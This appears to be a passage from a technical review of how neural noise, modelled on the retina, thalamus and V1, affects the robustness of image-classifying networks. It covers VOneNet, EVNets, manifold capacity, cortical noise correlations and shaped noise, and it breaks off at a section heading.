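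In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) moved to full-size ImageNet and gave the new stage its own noise. They call the resulting networks EVNets, for "early vision". The new stage has three channels for P cells, which compare colours, and one for M cells, which respond only to brightness. It processes the image in four steps.

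First comes light adaptation, which converts each value x to

x^γ / (x^γ + m^γ) − ½,

where m is the average over the image and γ sets the steepness. A value equal to the average becomes zero, and doubling the brightness of the whole picture changes nothing, because x and m double together. A centre-surround filter then gives each point at distance r from its centre the weight

exp(−r²/r_c²) − k · exp(−r²/r_s²),

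where r_c is the radius of the centre, r_s that of the wider surround, and k the surround's relative strength. The third step, contrast normalisation, divides each response by a measure of the contrast nearby, which limits the response to strong patterns. The last step adds the noise.

Neurons in the retina and thalamus are more reliable than those in V1 and have Fano factors below 1. Piper and colleagues therefore used less noise in the early stage and added just enough in V1 to bring its Fano factor to 1. The output of an EVNet's V1 model is about as noisy as that of a VOneNet, but some of the noise enters before the V1 filters, so V1 units that receive input from the same part of the image share some of their noise.

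They tuned the early stage to match six average properties of neurons in the thalamus, with mixed success. The model's P cells had a centre radius of 0.041 degrees, close to the measured 0.042, but the radius of the pattern that excited them most was 0.094 degrees, compared with a measured 0.236.

| Network | V1 predictivity | V1 response properties | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.271 | 0.637 | 18.8% |
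| VOneResNet50 | 0.375 | 0.754 | 31.6% |
| EVResNet50 | 0.364 | 0.826 | 48.9% |

The score for response properties compares the distributions of 22 properties between the network's units and V1 neurons. Most of the EVNet's gain came from two groups of properties: the size of the region a unit responds to, and how strongly a pattern outside that region suppresses the response. VOneNet had done no better than the plain ResNet50 on suppression. But the EVNet's V1 predictivity was slightly lower than VOneNet's. The early stage made V1 units behave more like neurons in standard laboratory tests, but it didn't help them predict the recorded responses to textures and visual noise.

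### Accuracy by size of perturbation

Piper and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD, averaging 32 noise samples per step. These were the accuracies under L-infinity limits:

| Limit in grey levels | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The early stage made no difference to accuracy at a quarter of a grey level and added 8 points at one grey level. At four grey levels the EVNet did almost as badly as the other two networks, and at sixteen its accuracy was zero. Attacks with L2 and L1 limits gave the same pattern. The added biology helps only over a narrow range of small perturbations.

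The comparison with adversarial training also depends on the range of attacks. Over twelve attacks, four for each measure of perturbation size, the EVNet averaged 28.3% accuracy and an adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 31.3%. On clean images, the adversarially trained network scored 62.4% and the EVNet 70.4%. VOneNet was less robust than the EVNet, averaging 26.1% under attack, but more accurate on clean images, at 72.9%. The loss of clean accuracy was larger with smaller networks behind the front end. In EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, the new front end raised accuracy under weaker attacks from 20.9% to 45.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 68.1% to 61.4%.

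On common corruptions, the EVNet scored 41.9%, compared with 40.4% for VOneNet and 38.8% for the plain network. A plain ResNet50 did much better, at 52.6%, when Piper and colleagues trained it with PRIME, a method that alters the training images in many random ways. Adding the EVNet front end raised this only to 53.2%. Under the twelve attacks, however, adding the front end more than doubled the PRIME-trained network's accuracy, from 14.3% to 30.7%. A noisy front end therefore protects against small adversarial perturbations in a way that varied training images do not.

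### Removing parts of an EVNet

To find out which parts mattered, Piper and colleagues trained versions of the network, each with one part missing. The accuracies under attack below are averages over the six weaker attacks, so they are higher than the twelve-attack averages. VOneResNet50 scored 50.5% under attack, 40.4% on corruptions and 72.9% on clean images.

| Part removed | Adversarial attacks | Common corruptions | Clean accuracy | Shape bias |
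|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 41.9% | 70.5% | 48.9% |
| P cells | 46.7% | 34.9% | 60.7% | 77.8% |
| M cells | 54.0% | 42.2% | 70.3% | 49.9% |
| Light adaptation | 55.1% | 40.4% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Contrast normalisation | 53.5% | 41.7% | 70.7% | 48.0% |
| Noise before V1 | 48.5% | 41.9% | 72.6% | – |
| V1 stage | 51.8% | 42.7% | 71.6% | – |

Removing the early noise lowered accuracy under attack by 5.3 points and raised clean accuracy by 2.1. Piper and colleagues increased the noise in V1 to compensate, keeping the Fano factor there at 1, so they mainly measured the effect of where the noise enters. With all the noise in V1, the network did slightly worse under attack than VOneNet, so the EVNet's advantage over VOneNet depended on the early noise and not on the retinal filters alone. The early noise may help because V1 units share it, so later layers cannot remove it by averaging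 over those units.

Removing the V1 stage from the EVNet lowered its accuracy under attack by 2 points and slightly raised its accuracy on corrupted and clean images. A noisy front end with centre-surround filters but no oriented ones thus did at least as well under attack as VOneNet, the V1 model that started this line of research. Removing the M cells or contrast normalisation also hardly changed accuracy. It did undo most of the gain in the score for V1 response properties, which fell from 0.826 to 0.763 and 0.768 respectively, so that score and robustness evidently do not depend on the same parts.

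Piper and colleagues also found that the later layers had adapted closely to the noise. Accuracy on clean images fell when they averaged the front end's output over several passes, which gives the later layers a cleaner signal. Averaging the network's final outputs improved accuracy slightly.

### What the rise in shape bias means

Of these results, shape bias comes closest to a claim about features shared with humans. The test uses images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People mostly choose the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to choose the texture, so the rise from 18.8% to 31.6% and then 48.9% looks like movement towards human vision.

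It is unclear whether noise contributed to this. VOneNet differs from the plain network in both its filters and its noise, so the first increase could come from either. The supplement to Piper and colleagues' work reports shape bias for EVNets that lack P cells, M cells, light adaptation or contrast normalisation, but not for an EVNet that lacks the early noise.

The measured removals fit poorly with the view that shape bias reflects faithful biology, because in both cases a less complete model of early vision made more human-like choices. Removing P cells raised shape bias to 77.8%, the highest of all, although the network lost all colour information and about 10 points of clean accuracy. Shape bias probably rose because the larger filters of the remaining M cells blocked fine texture. Removing light adaptation raised shape bias to 70.0%.

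Shape bias is also a ratio, so it can rise because a network has become worse at textures without becoming better at shapes. Piper and colleagues' results on Stylized-ImageNet suggest that this happened. The dataset consists of photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which keeps the shapes but replaces the textures, so a network needs shape to classify them. Accuracy on 16 classes of these images was 36.3% for the plain ResNet50, 38.8% for VOneNet and 38.6% for the EVNet. The EVNet's shape bias was 17 points higher than VOneNet's, but it was no more accurate on these images.

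*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) avoids this weakness by using pairs of pictures that show different objects but contain the same patches in different arrangements. A network has to recognise both objects, which it can't do from the patches alone. Of the 86 models tested, large transformers (networks that can relate distant parts of an image directly) such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2 scored highest. These have no simulated V1 and no neural noise, so noise is evidently not needed for sensitivity to overall shape, though it may still help a small convolutional network.

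### How much biology the benefit needs

The case for biological detail is strongest for common corruptions. In networks without noise, drawing the filters in the proportions found in V1 raised the score by about two points. Biological detail has mattered less for adversarial perturbations. Changing the proportions of the filters did not hurt VOneNet, removing the whole V1 stage lowered an EVNet's score by 2 points, and wavelets chosen without reference to biology outperformed the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10.

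The random filters failed, so a fixed filter with noise isn't always enough. The successful alternatives have a lot in common with early vision. The wavelets in a scattering transform are nearly the same functions as Gabor filters, and taking the size of their response is close to what the VOneBlock's complex cells do. Su and Kempe replaced the measurements from monkeys but kept the general kind of feature. Centre-surround filters differ from both, but they also respond to local contrast and ignore uniform areas.

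The most plausible reading is that noise needs to come after filters of roughly this family, but that their exact match to primate neurons adds little protection against attack. There is still little evidence for this, because no experiment here varied the filters while holding constant the noise relative to the response, the number of noisy units and the clean accuracy. A simple first test would be to add enough noise to random filters to lower clean accuracy by 6 points, as it did with the VOneBlock. If the network became as robust as one with V1 filters, even the general family would be unnecessary.

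## Measurements inside noisy networks

A network can stay accurate under attack either because its layers shrink the perturbation or because noise hides it. Accuracy alone does not show which, so in 2021 Dapello and colleagues examined the responses inside VOneNet layer by layer and compared them with those of an adversarially trained network.

### Responses as clouds of points

A layer's response to an image can be plotted as a single point on a graph where each axis shows one unit's activity. As Chung and Abbott (2021) explain in *Neural population geometry*, neural noise moves the point a little each time the same image appears, so repeated presentations produce a cloud of points. Researchers call this cloud a manifold, although the noise usually keeps it from meeting the mathematical definition.

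Dapello and colleagues studied two kinds of manifold, or cloud of responses. An "exemplar manifold" contains many responses to one image, which differ because of noise, perturbations or both. A "class manifold" contains the responses to many images of the same class.

Capacity measures how many clouds a layer can hold before a simple classifier fails to separate them. For example, a layer with two units might give one fixed response to each of four images. There are 16 ways to label each image A or B. A straight line through the origin can separate the As from the Bs in 8 of them, because it can pass between any two neighbouring points or leave all four on one side. If noise turns the two middle points into overlapping clouds, no line fits between them, and only 6 of the 16 labellings remain separable.

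The capacity is the number of clouds per unit at which a flat boundary can separate about half of all random labellings. Four images on two noiseless units give a capacity of 2. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives 2 as the highest possible value and 2/M as the capacity for clouds of M unrelated points. For unaltered photographs, VOneNet's capacity was 0.13 just after the noise. At that value, a thousand units could separate about 130 photographs, compared with 2,000 without noise. By the last layer before classification, the capacity had risen to 0.91, so the later layers had removed much of the scatter.

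The width of a cloud is w = R√D, where R is its radius relative to the distance between clouds and D is the number of directions in which it spreads. A cloud with a radius of 0.5 in 16 directions is as wide as one with a radius of 1 in 4 directions. For randomly placed clouds of small radius, the capacity α depends mainly on the width:

1/α ≈ ∫ (w − t)² φ(t) dt, for t from −∞ to w,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. A width of 0 gives a capacity of 2, a width of 1 gives 0.52, and a width of 2 gives 0.20. Capacity also falls when the centres of the clouds lie in similar directions.

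### Two ways to withstand a perturbation

Dapello and colleagues took 100 photographs and made 50 perturbed versions of each, using a single gradient step from a random starting point. They then tracked each set of images through the layers of four networks: a plain ResNet50, an adversarially trained one, VOneNet, and a Gaussian variant of VOneNet with the same amount of noise in every unit.

With perturbations of up to eight grey levels, the clouds in the adversarially trained network kept roughly the same width from the first layers to the last, because its training had made it map slightly different images to nearby responses. The clouds grew in the plain ResNet50 and in the two noisy networks. In the noisy networks, the noise layer also left them highly entangled. By this measure, VOneNet looks more like the fragile ResNet50 than the robust, adversarially trained network.

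In the plain network, an unaltered image always produces the same response, so any spread comes from the perturbations, whereas in VOneNet, noise spreads the responses to an unaltered image into a wide cloud. For small perturbations, the cloud of perturbed responses had almost the same capacity as the cloud for the unaltered image, which suggests that the perturbations moved the responses little further than the noise already did.

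This pattern depended on the noise, not the V1 filters. A ResNet50 with noise after its first block also showed it, while a VOneNet trained and tested without noise behaved like the plain network.

Random perturbations of the same size gave largely the same results as adversarial ones. Dapello and colleagues tested this to rule out the possibility that the networks differed only because each had received its own set of adversarial images. But random perturbations rarely fool even a plain network, so a measure that responds similarly to both kinds misses part of what makes adversarial ones dangerous.

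The class manifolds are more closely related to accuracy. To measure them, the group used PGD to attack 50 photographs from each of 50 classes. The attacks widened the manifolds fastest in the plain network, more slowly in the noisy networks and slowest in the adversarially trained one. Across networks and attack strengths, capacity in the last layer predicted accuracy. These attacks did not average the gradient over noise samples, so a stronger attack might have widened the noisy networks' manifolds further.

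### Gaussian noise in place of Poisson-like noise

The Gaussian variant of VOneNet was only slightly less robust than the original against PGD with eight gradient samples per step, and the clouds in the two networks changed similarly. Dapello and colleagues concluded that robustness does not require Poisson-like noise.

This seems to conflict with Su and Kempe's finding that constant noise gave the VOneBlock no robustness. The amount of noise may explain the difference. The Gaussian variant's noise had a standard deviation equal to the average response of the VOneBlock's units to natural images. If that average was close to the level for which the VOneBlock was designed, the standard deviation was about 0.73, compared with 0.35 on the same scale for Su and Kempe's strongest setting.

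### Measuring the overlap

If noise hides a perturbation, a classifier that sees only the noisy responses should struggle to tell whether the image was perturbed. Dapello and colleagues tested this by collecting responses at the noise layer to a clean image and to perturbed versions of it. They trained a linear support vector machine, which fits the flat boundary with the widest margin, to separate the two groups, and tested it on a held-out fifth of the responses. They defined the overlap as the classifier's error rate divided by that of random guessing. A classifier that is wrong 40% of the time gives an overlap of 0.8, and one that is never wrong gives 0.

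The group ran the test on VOneNet, on a smaller Gaussian version for CIFAR-10 and on a hearing network. In all three, the overlap was greatest for small perturbations. As the perturbations grew, the overlap shrank and accuracy fell. This is direct evidence for the hiding explanation and fits VOneNet's failure against large perturbations.

The level of the overlap is harder to interpret than its decline. If the support vector machine were the best possible test, an overlap of 0.8 would mean that the perturbation could change any output probability by at most 20 points, by the bound on noisy responses. But a better test probably existed, because the support vector machine received only 5,000 random combinations of VOneNet's 1.6 million noisy units. Each combination contains as much noise as a single unit but only a small part of the shift that the perturbation causes. If the noise is equal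 and independent across units, the shift becomes about 18 times smaller relative to the noise (√(1,600,000/5,000) ≈ 18). A shift of four standard deviations, which a test on all the units would detect almost every time, would then shrink to 0.22 standard deviations and give an overlap of about 0.91.

The perturbed group also combined responses to many perturbations of the same image, which are harder to separate from the clean responses than responses to a single perturbation would be. The measured overlap is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how well the noise hides a single perturbation from the later layers.

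### How much noise is best

More noise hides larger perturbations, but it also makes the clouds of different classes overlap. Dapello and colleagues measured both effects by training the CIFAR-10 network with different amounts of Gaussian noise, up to a standard deviation of 10, in a layer whose average response was only 0.42. As the noise increased, clean and perturbed responses overlapped more, but the class clouds widened and their capacity fell. Clean accuracy declined steadily, while accuracy under attack rose up to an intermediate noise level and then fell.

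Feature selection also predicts a peak, so the peak does not prove that overlap causes the robustness. In the earlier example with a strong and a faint cue, the best noiseless classifier relies on the faint cue and is never right under attack. With noise of standard deviation 1, a classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 87% of the time under the same attack. With a standard deviation of 4, it is right only 64% of the time, because the noise obscures the strong cue as well.

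When the group raised the variance of Poisson-like noise relative to the mean response, accuracy under attack increased and then levelled off, instead of eventually falling as it did with constant noise. They suggest that this is because the noise depends on each unit's activity. With this noise, a silent unit has no noise, so information about which units are silent survives however strong the noise becomes. Too much constant noise destroys robustness, but this may not be true of noise that scales with activity.

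The best amount of noise also depends on the disturbance. Preble and colleagues varied the noise variance in their clothing classifier. Under a strong white-box attack, accuracy was 55% with an average variance of 2 per unit and 45% with a variance of 0.5. On images with motion blur, the smaller variance did better, with 70% accuracy compared with 64%. More noise again lowered accuracy on clean images.

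Their experiments also show that the direction of the noise can matter as much as its amount. They recorded how attacks changed the responses of one layer, then added noise that varied most in the same directions. The network kept 54% accuracy under attack, compared with 26% when the same total variance was spread equally and independently over all units. Noise along the directions in which attacks move the responses can hide a perturbation while blurring the classes less. Noise modelled on the network's responses to images with random static worked about as well, so the noise can be shaped without using attacks. Preble and colleagues still think the loss of clean accuracy suggests that they have not found the ideal shape for the noise.

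### A noisy simulated ear

To test whether these results extend beyond vision, Dapello and colleagues used their hearing network, a ResNet50 that takes its input from a noisy model of the ear. The ear model simulates the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies, with 211 filters between 50 Hz and 10 kHz.

They had no suitable neural recordings to set the noise level, so they tried five levels between 0.03 and 0.5. Robustness peaked at 0.125, where the noise was about as large as the average cochlear response. The Gaussian VOneNet has a similar ratio of noise to response, but by design rather than through a search.

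The attacks changed the sound wave by at most 0.001 at any moment, or 1% of the recording's typical amplitude. At this limit, the noisy network was only slightly less accurate than an adversarially trained one. Training it on eight graphics processors took about 18 hours, compared with 114 hours for the adversarially trained network. People can often hear sound perturbations of this kind, so the attack is not exactly equivalent to an invisible change to a picture.

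With its noise on, the hearing network resembled VOneNet in that both clean and perturbed sounds produced wide clouds that were hard to separate. When the group switched the noise off in the trained network, the clouds became compact, much like those in the adversarially trained network. Training with noise had evidently made the later layers keep slightly different sounds close together, as expected from Bishop's penalty on sensitivity. The noisy network therefore seems to be protected both by its trained weights, which shrink small perturbations, and by its noise, which hides part of what remains.

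It is less clear whether VOneNet's later layers learned the same thing. VOneNet also keeps part of its robustness with the noise off, but Dapello and colleagues did not report its geometry in that condition. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*. They showed videos to networks and measured how sharply the path of responses turned from one frame to the next. Earlier work had found that human perception makes a video's path straighter than it is in the pixels. Adversarially trained image classifiers mostly straightened the path too.

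In a VOneNet, the path became straighter up to the noise layer and then much more crooked than in the pixels. Much of that jump is unavoidable, since a path made only of independent noise turns by about 120 degrees at each frame. In the more informative test, with the noise off, the path was straighter but still became more crooked after the V1 stage. Harrington and colleagues concluded that adversarial training straightens responses and that robustness by itself does not. They tested only one noisy network, and straightness differs from the width of a cloud, so their result doesn't contradict the hearing experiment, but it does suggest that training with noise and adversarial training can produce different representations.

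### Overlap and human-shared features

Dapello and colleagues inferred from the hearing network's robustness that noise helps it learn a more human-like representation. The overlap does not support this inference, because it is measured between an image or sound and perturbed copies of it. It shows how well noise hides the change, whatever feature the network uses for recognition. A network that recognised horses by a watermark could show the same overlap as one that recognised them by shape. The compact clouds in the hearing network have the same limitation, because a network can become less sensitive to small changes in any feature.

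Equally robust networks can have different features. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, compared an AlexNet that had a VOneBlock, a noisy model of V1, with one that blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution. The two were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations. For each network, the group generated images that produced nearly the same activity as a natural photograph, then asked people what the images showed. People recognised the blurring network's images more often than the VOneBlock network's.

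## How closely the added noise resembles the brain's

The noise in VOneNet copies one property of cortical neurons, which is that their variance grows with their mean response. This is a reasonable first approximation, since *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) puts the Fano factor near 1 for most neurons in sensory cortex. But the brain's noise also has structure across neurons and over time, and that structure largely determines whether noise could protect a brain as it seems to protect a network.

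### What pooling does to the noise

Dapello and colleagues scaled the VOneBlock's responses to an average of 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds. With Poisson noise, the signal-to-noise ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation) is the square root of the mean, which is 0.57 here. At the same firing rate, a window ten times as long would contain 3.24 spikes, for a ratio of 1.8. Averaging over 100 neurons with independent noise multiplies either ratio by ten, giving 5.7 and 18. Longer windows help somewhat less in practice because the average firing rate drops. The measured average of 1.38 spikes in 200 milliseconds gives a ratio of 1.2.

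A serious objection is that a brain that pooled its neurons' responses over time would average away much of the noise that is supposed to protect it. VOneNet classifies a picture from one noisy sample, but a person who looks at the picture for a second gets forty windows of 25 milliseconds. If the noise is independent between windows, averaging all forty makes it 6.3 times smaller. For a perturbation with a d/s of 0.2, this raises the bound on noisy responses from 8 points to 47.

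Pooling also weakens the argument that noise selects robust features. In the earlier example, pooling 400 units with independent noise made a faint cue almost as reliable as a strong one. Averaging over time has the same effect, so a brain that learned from averaged responses would have less reason to ignore faint cues.

### Noise that neurons share

Pooling works this well only if the noise is independent. If each of n neurons has noise variance s² and every pair has a noise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

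s² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

This is s²/n when ρ = 0, but when ρ = 0.1 it never falls below s²/10, however many neurons contribute. A hundred neurons then raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 3.0 instead of 10, and adding more neurons can't raise that factor above 3.2. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the factor to 10.

Most estimates of noise correlations between cortical neurons lie between 0.1 and 0.3, although some recordings from macaque V1, with short windows and few spikes, gave values much closer to zero. In mice, *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* reports that V1 neurons shared a larger part of their variability than neurons in other visual areas. Noise correlations are therefore the natural reply to the pooling objection. This reply doesn't apply to VOneNet, because its units have independent noise, unlike those of EVNets.

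### Which correlations harm a code

Positively correlated noise makes pooling less effective when neurons respond to a stimulus in the same way, but more effective when they respond in opposite ways. Suppose two neurons have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and a faint stripe raises both responses by 1. The best readout adds the responses, giving a signal of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.73. The ratio is 1.15, compared with 1.41 if the noise were independent. If the stripe instead raises one response by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the best readout subtracts them, which cancels much of the shared noise and raises the ratio to 2.

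Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2016), in *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, use a measure of information that extends this to any number of neurons:

I = f′ · Σ⁻¹ · f′,

where f′ is the change in the neurons' mean responses for a small change in the stimulus, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which holds every neuron's variance and every pair's covariance. I is the precision with which the best linear readout can estimate the stimulus. Now add a noise component of variance ε along f′ itself. If I₀ is the information without this component, the formula gives

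I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀).

Adding neurons can increase I₀ without limit, but I never exceeds 1/ε. With ε = 0.001, the maximum is 1,000, and raising I₀ from 100 to 10,000 raises I only from 91 to 909. Neuroscientists call such noise "differential correlations". It looks exactly like a small change in the stimulus, so no readout can remove it.

This component can be very hard to see in recordings. Zylberberg and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 neurons with identical mean responses and equal information. Both had average Fano factors near 1 and average correlations near zero, so the average correlation, the usual summary of a recording, would not distinguish them. In one population, the extra noise lay along f′, and in the other it lay at a slight angle to f′. When they added noise at the next stage of processing, the second population lost far more of its information. So the kind of noise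 that most limits a population's information can also protect the remaining information from later noise.

An adversarial perturbation shifts the neurons' mean responses by a vector d. If Σ is the noise covariance, d · Σ⁻¹ · d is the square of the effective d/s. Noise that neurons share along one direction hides shifts in that direction, but an attacker who knows Σ can look for a perturbation that shifts the responses in a direction with less noise. To protect a brain that pools many neurons, the shared noise would have to cover every direction that later areas are sensitive to and in which a small change to the image can shift the responses.

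Noise that enters before V1 comes closest to meeting this requirement. Random variation in the light or the retina passes through the same filters as a change to the image, so it affects V1 neurons together, in the same patterns that image changes produce. Looking for longer can still average this noise out if it is independent from moment to moment.

### Gain, movement and attention

Much of the shared variability in the cortex may be of a kind that hides little. A common model multiplies each neuron's response to the stimulus by a gain that drifts between presentations, and then generates Poisson spikes at the resulting rate. If the gain has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of σ, a neuron with a mean count of μ has variance

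μ + σ²μ².

With σ = 0.3, the gain contributes 3% of the variance at a mean of 0.324 spikes, 23% at 3.24 and 74% at 32.4. Poisson noise therefore describes spike counts well in the short windows that VOneNet imitates, but poorly in longer ones. In one V1 neuron of an anaesthetised macaque, gain accounted for about 90% of the variance in one-second spike counts between presentations of the same stimulus.

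If 100 neurons shared a gain with σ = 0.3, pooling them over 250 milliseconds would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.3 instead of 18. This supports the reply from noise correlations less than it seems to, because a shared gain scales all the responses without changing their proportions. If neurons tuned to vertical edges fire twice as much as those tuned to horizontal ones, they still do so when every rate falls by 30%. A readout that compares neurons can therefore ignore the gain and still detect an adversarial perturbation that changes the proportions.

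In *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015) found that a common gain and an additive offset whose size varies across neurons largely explained the shared variability in their recordings from visual cortex. Noise with only these two factors can hide only shifts that resemble them. Fluctuating attention is one likely source of the shared variability, and Denfield, Ecker and colleagues (2018) link the two in V1 in *Attentional fluctuations induce shared variability in macaque primary visual cortex*.

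Some of the variability also carries information about the animal. In recordings of more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice in darkness, a summary of the animals' facial movements predicted about 45% of the explainable variance. When the mice saw images, the visual responses added to this ongoing activity in directions perpendicular to it. Activity perpendicular to a visual response can't mask a change in that response, however large the activity is.

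The result may not extend to primates, whose V1 is the model for VOneNet. In *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023) filmed two macaques while recording from V1 and neighbouring areas. Movement helped to predict the activity of 67% of the recorded units when the monkeys' eyes moved freely, but 5% when they held their gaze still. Most of the apparent effect of movement thus came from changes in what the monkeys saw. The effect of attention was about ten times as large as that of movement.

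The brain's noise also varies in ways that a single formula misses. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) reports that in V1 of 31 mice, the size and orientation of the cloud of responses changed from one natural scene to the next. The mice differed from one another about as much in the shape of their noise as in their average responses. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* adds that variability drops when a stimulus appears. The VOneBlock's noise follows the same rule for every image and is independent across units, so it has no correlations that could change.

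Cortical noise could still have a small shared component along the directions that matter for recognition. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* describes signal and noise covariance as similar in cortex, which makes the code highly redundant and supports this possibility. But correlations between pairs of neurons are weak evidence for it, and no one has shown that cortical noise covers the shifts that adversarial perturbations cause. For now, the pooling objection still counts against the claim that noise hides perturbations from the brain, though it is weaker against the claim that noise teaches the brain to ignore certain changes.

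### Noise that imitates unseen examples

In one theory, shared noise has a different purpose, which is to help a learner generalize from few examples. Someone who has seen only one chair needs to know how else chairs can look, and noise could help by spreading the response to that chair over responses that other chairs might produce. Venkatesh, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Cortical Varibility in Supporting Few-Shot Generalization*, derived three predictions from a simple Gaussian version of this idea. The best noise varies most in the directions in which members of a class differ. With two classes, it shrinks at right angles to the boundary between them. It also shrinks in every direction as the learner sees more examples.

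Recordings from the visual cortex of mice matched all three predictions. The variability aligned with the variation within classes, shrank in a task-specific direction when the mice engaged in a task, and shrank in all directions as the images became familiar. These are correlations, and engagement or familiarity could reduce variability for reasons unrelated to generalisation. To test the effect of noise directly, Venkatesh and colleagues added suitably correlated noise to the middle layers of a convolutional network, which helped it recognise rotated images.

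Attention seems to work differently in people. Venkatesh et al. (2023) found in *The Variability of Representations in Mice and Humans* that selective attention improved the signal-to-noise ratio mainly by strengthening the response to the attended category.

Differential correlations add noise along the direction that distinguishes the stimuli, and pooling neurons' responses cannot average this noise out. The theory requires nearly the opposite, with noise smallest in the direction that distinguishes the classes. If the theory is right, cortical noise would do little to hide a perturbation that pushes an image towards another class. Its benefit would come during learning, when later areas could use it to work out which differences to ignore.

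### Noise shaped by changes to the image

Preble and colleagues extended the rotation experiment to adversarial attacks and many kinds of image damage. Their clothing classifier has three convolutional layers and three further layers. They computed a covariance matrix from the differences between one layer's responses to clean and altered versions of the training images. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, froze the weights up to that point and retrained the later ones on clean images.

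They compared this shaped noise with two simpler kinds. One kept each unit's own variance but removed the correlations, and the other gave every unit the same variance. All three had the same average variance per unit, so any difference came from how the noise was distributed. The table gives accuracy with the noise in the second layer.

| Change to the image | Shaped noise | No correlations | Equal variances | No noise |
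|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Black square over part of the image | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Reduced contrast | 49% | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square is an attack that uses no gradients. Both could change each pixel by 16% of the range from black to white, or about 41 grey levels. (The paper's text gives 55% for AutoPGD at nearly this strength, but that number matches its results for a limit of 10%.)

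For motion blur and rotation, the benefit came from the correlations in the noise. Blur changes the activity of many units at once in a particular pattern, which independent noise almost never reproduces. Noise with these correlations often does, so the later layers learn to ignore the pattern.

However, the noise was shaped using the same kind of damage that the network was then tested on. Noise shaped by one natural change usually gave little or no protection against another. The main exceptions were closely related changes, such as two kinds of static, or snow and increased brightness. The method therefore works as if the network had been given information about the damage in advance. Preble and colleagues did not report a comparison with the obvious alternative, which is to train the network on blurred or rotated pictures. They conclude that their noise does not encode a universal invariance.

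Noise shaped by one white-box attack transferred to other white-box attacks. But Preble and colleagues don't describe any averaging over the noise, and they don't specify whether the attacks in the tests used the gradients of the noisy network or of the original one. Attacks that used the original network's gradients would have been designed for a different network from the one tested. A single noisy gradient could also be less reliable under shaped noise, because that noise is strongest in the directions the attack needs. The 33% is therefore an upper limit, and part of its lead over the 4% could come from a weak attack. The results for blur and rotation don't have this problem, because those changes don't depend on gradients.

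Even so, shaped noise protected networks less than adversarial training did, and it was generally less effective than plain Gaussian pixel noise against weak and moderate attacks. Combining the two kinds of noise gave more protection than either alone, especially against strong attacks.

The benefit of correlations also depended on the layer. With a limit of 10%, shaped noise did best in the second layer, but in the first layer it kept only 49% accuracy under AutoPGD, compared with 56% for noise without correlations and 50% for noise with equal variances. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that more realistic correlations would help against attacks in networks like VOneNet, which add noise at the front. Preble and colleagues suggest that attacks may target individual units in the first layer, where extra variance in the vulnerable units would be enough, but they did not test this.

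In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and added noise after its first block. Shaped noise again gave the highest accuracy under PGD when they chose the best noise level for the attack, so the effect is not limited to one small convolutional network.

The way the method obtains the noise is less brain-like, because it needs clean and altered versions of the same image and information about which versions belong together. Preble and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, and suggest that evolution and learning rules local to each synapse could shape the brain's noise instead.

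### Learned noise and spiking networks

A network can also learn its noise through backpropagation. Preble and colleagues cite two such methods. Parametric noise injection (2018) adds independent noise to a network's activity or weights, while coloured noise injection (2020) learns correlated noise and applies it to the weights. Learned noise needs some safeguard, because noise usually raises the training loss, so ordinary training would tend to shrink it towards zero. Results from networks that set their own noise level provide little evidence about whether the level found in the cortex is useful.

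Spiking networks place the noise closer to where neurons have it. Ma, Yan and Tang (2023), in *Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning*, simulated neurons whose voltage u leaks away over time while input builds it up:

uₜ = τuₜ₋₁ + input + ε,

where τ sets the leak and ε is Gaussian noise. The neuron fires when u crosses a threshold. Without noise, a tiny change in the input usually has no effect and occasionally adds or removes a whole spike, so there is no useful gradient. With noise, the probability of a spike changes smoothly, and the learning rule can follow that probability.

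On CIFAR-10, one of these noisy networks reached 93.9% clean accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the same network without noise. The noisy networks also kept more of their accuracy under adversarial attacks and when Ma and colleagues randomly disturbed the spikes. One of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method, is a weak test of a noisy network because it takes only one gradient step.

Ma and colleagues also found that the networks' predictions were more stable when firing rates varied less between runs. They take this as a sign that the networks learned to rely on spike counts instead of exact spike times. Counting spikes pools them over time, so the networks seem to have learned to average out part of their noise.

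### Noise as a learning signal

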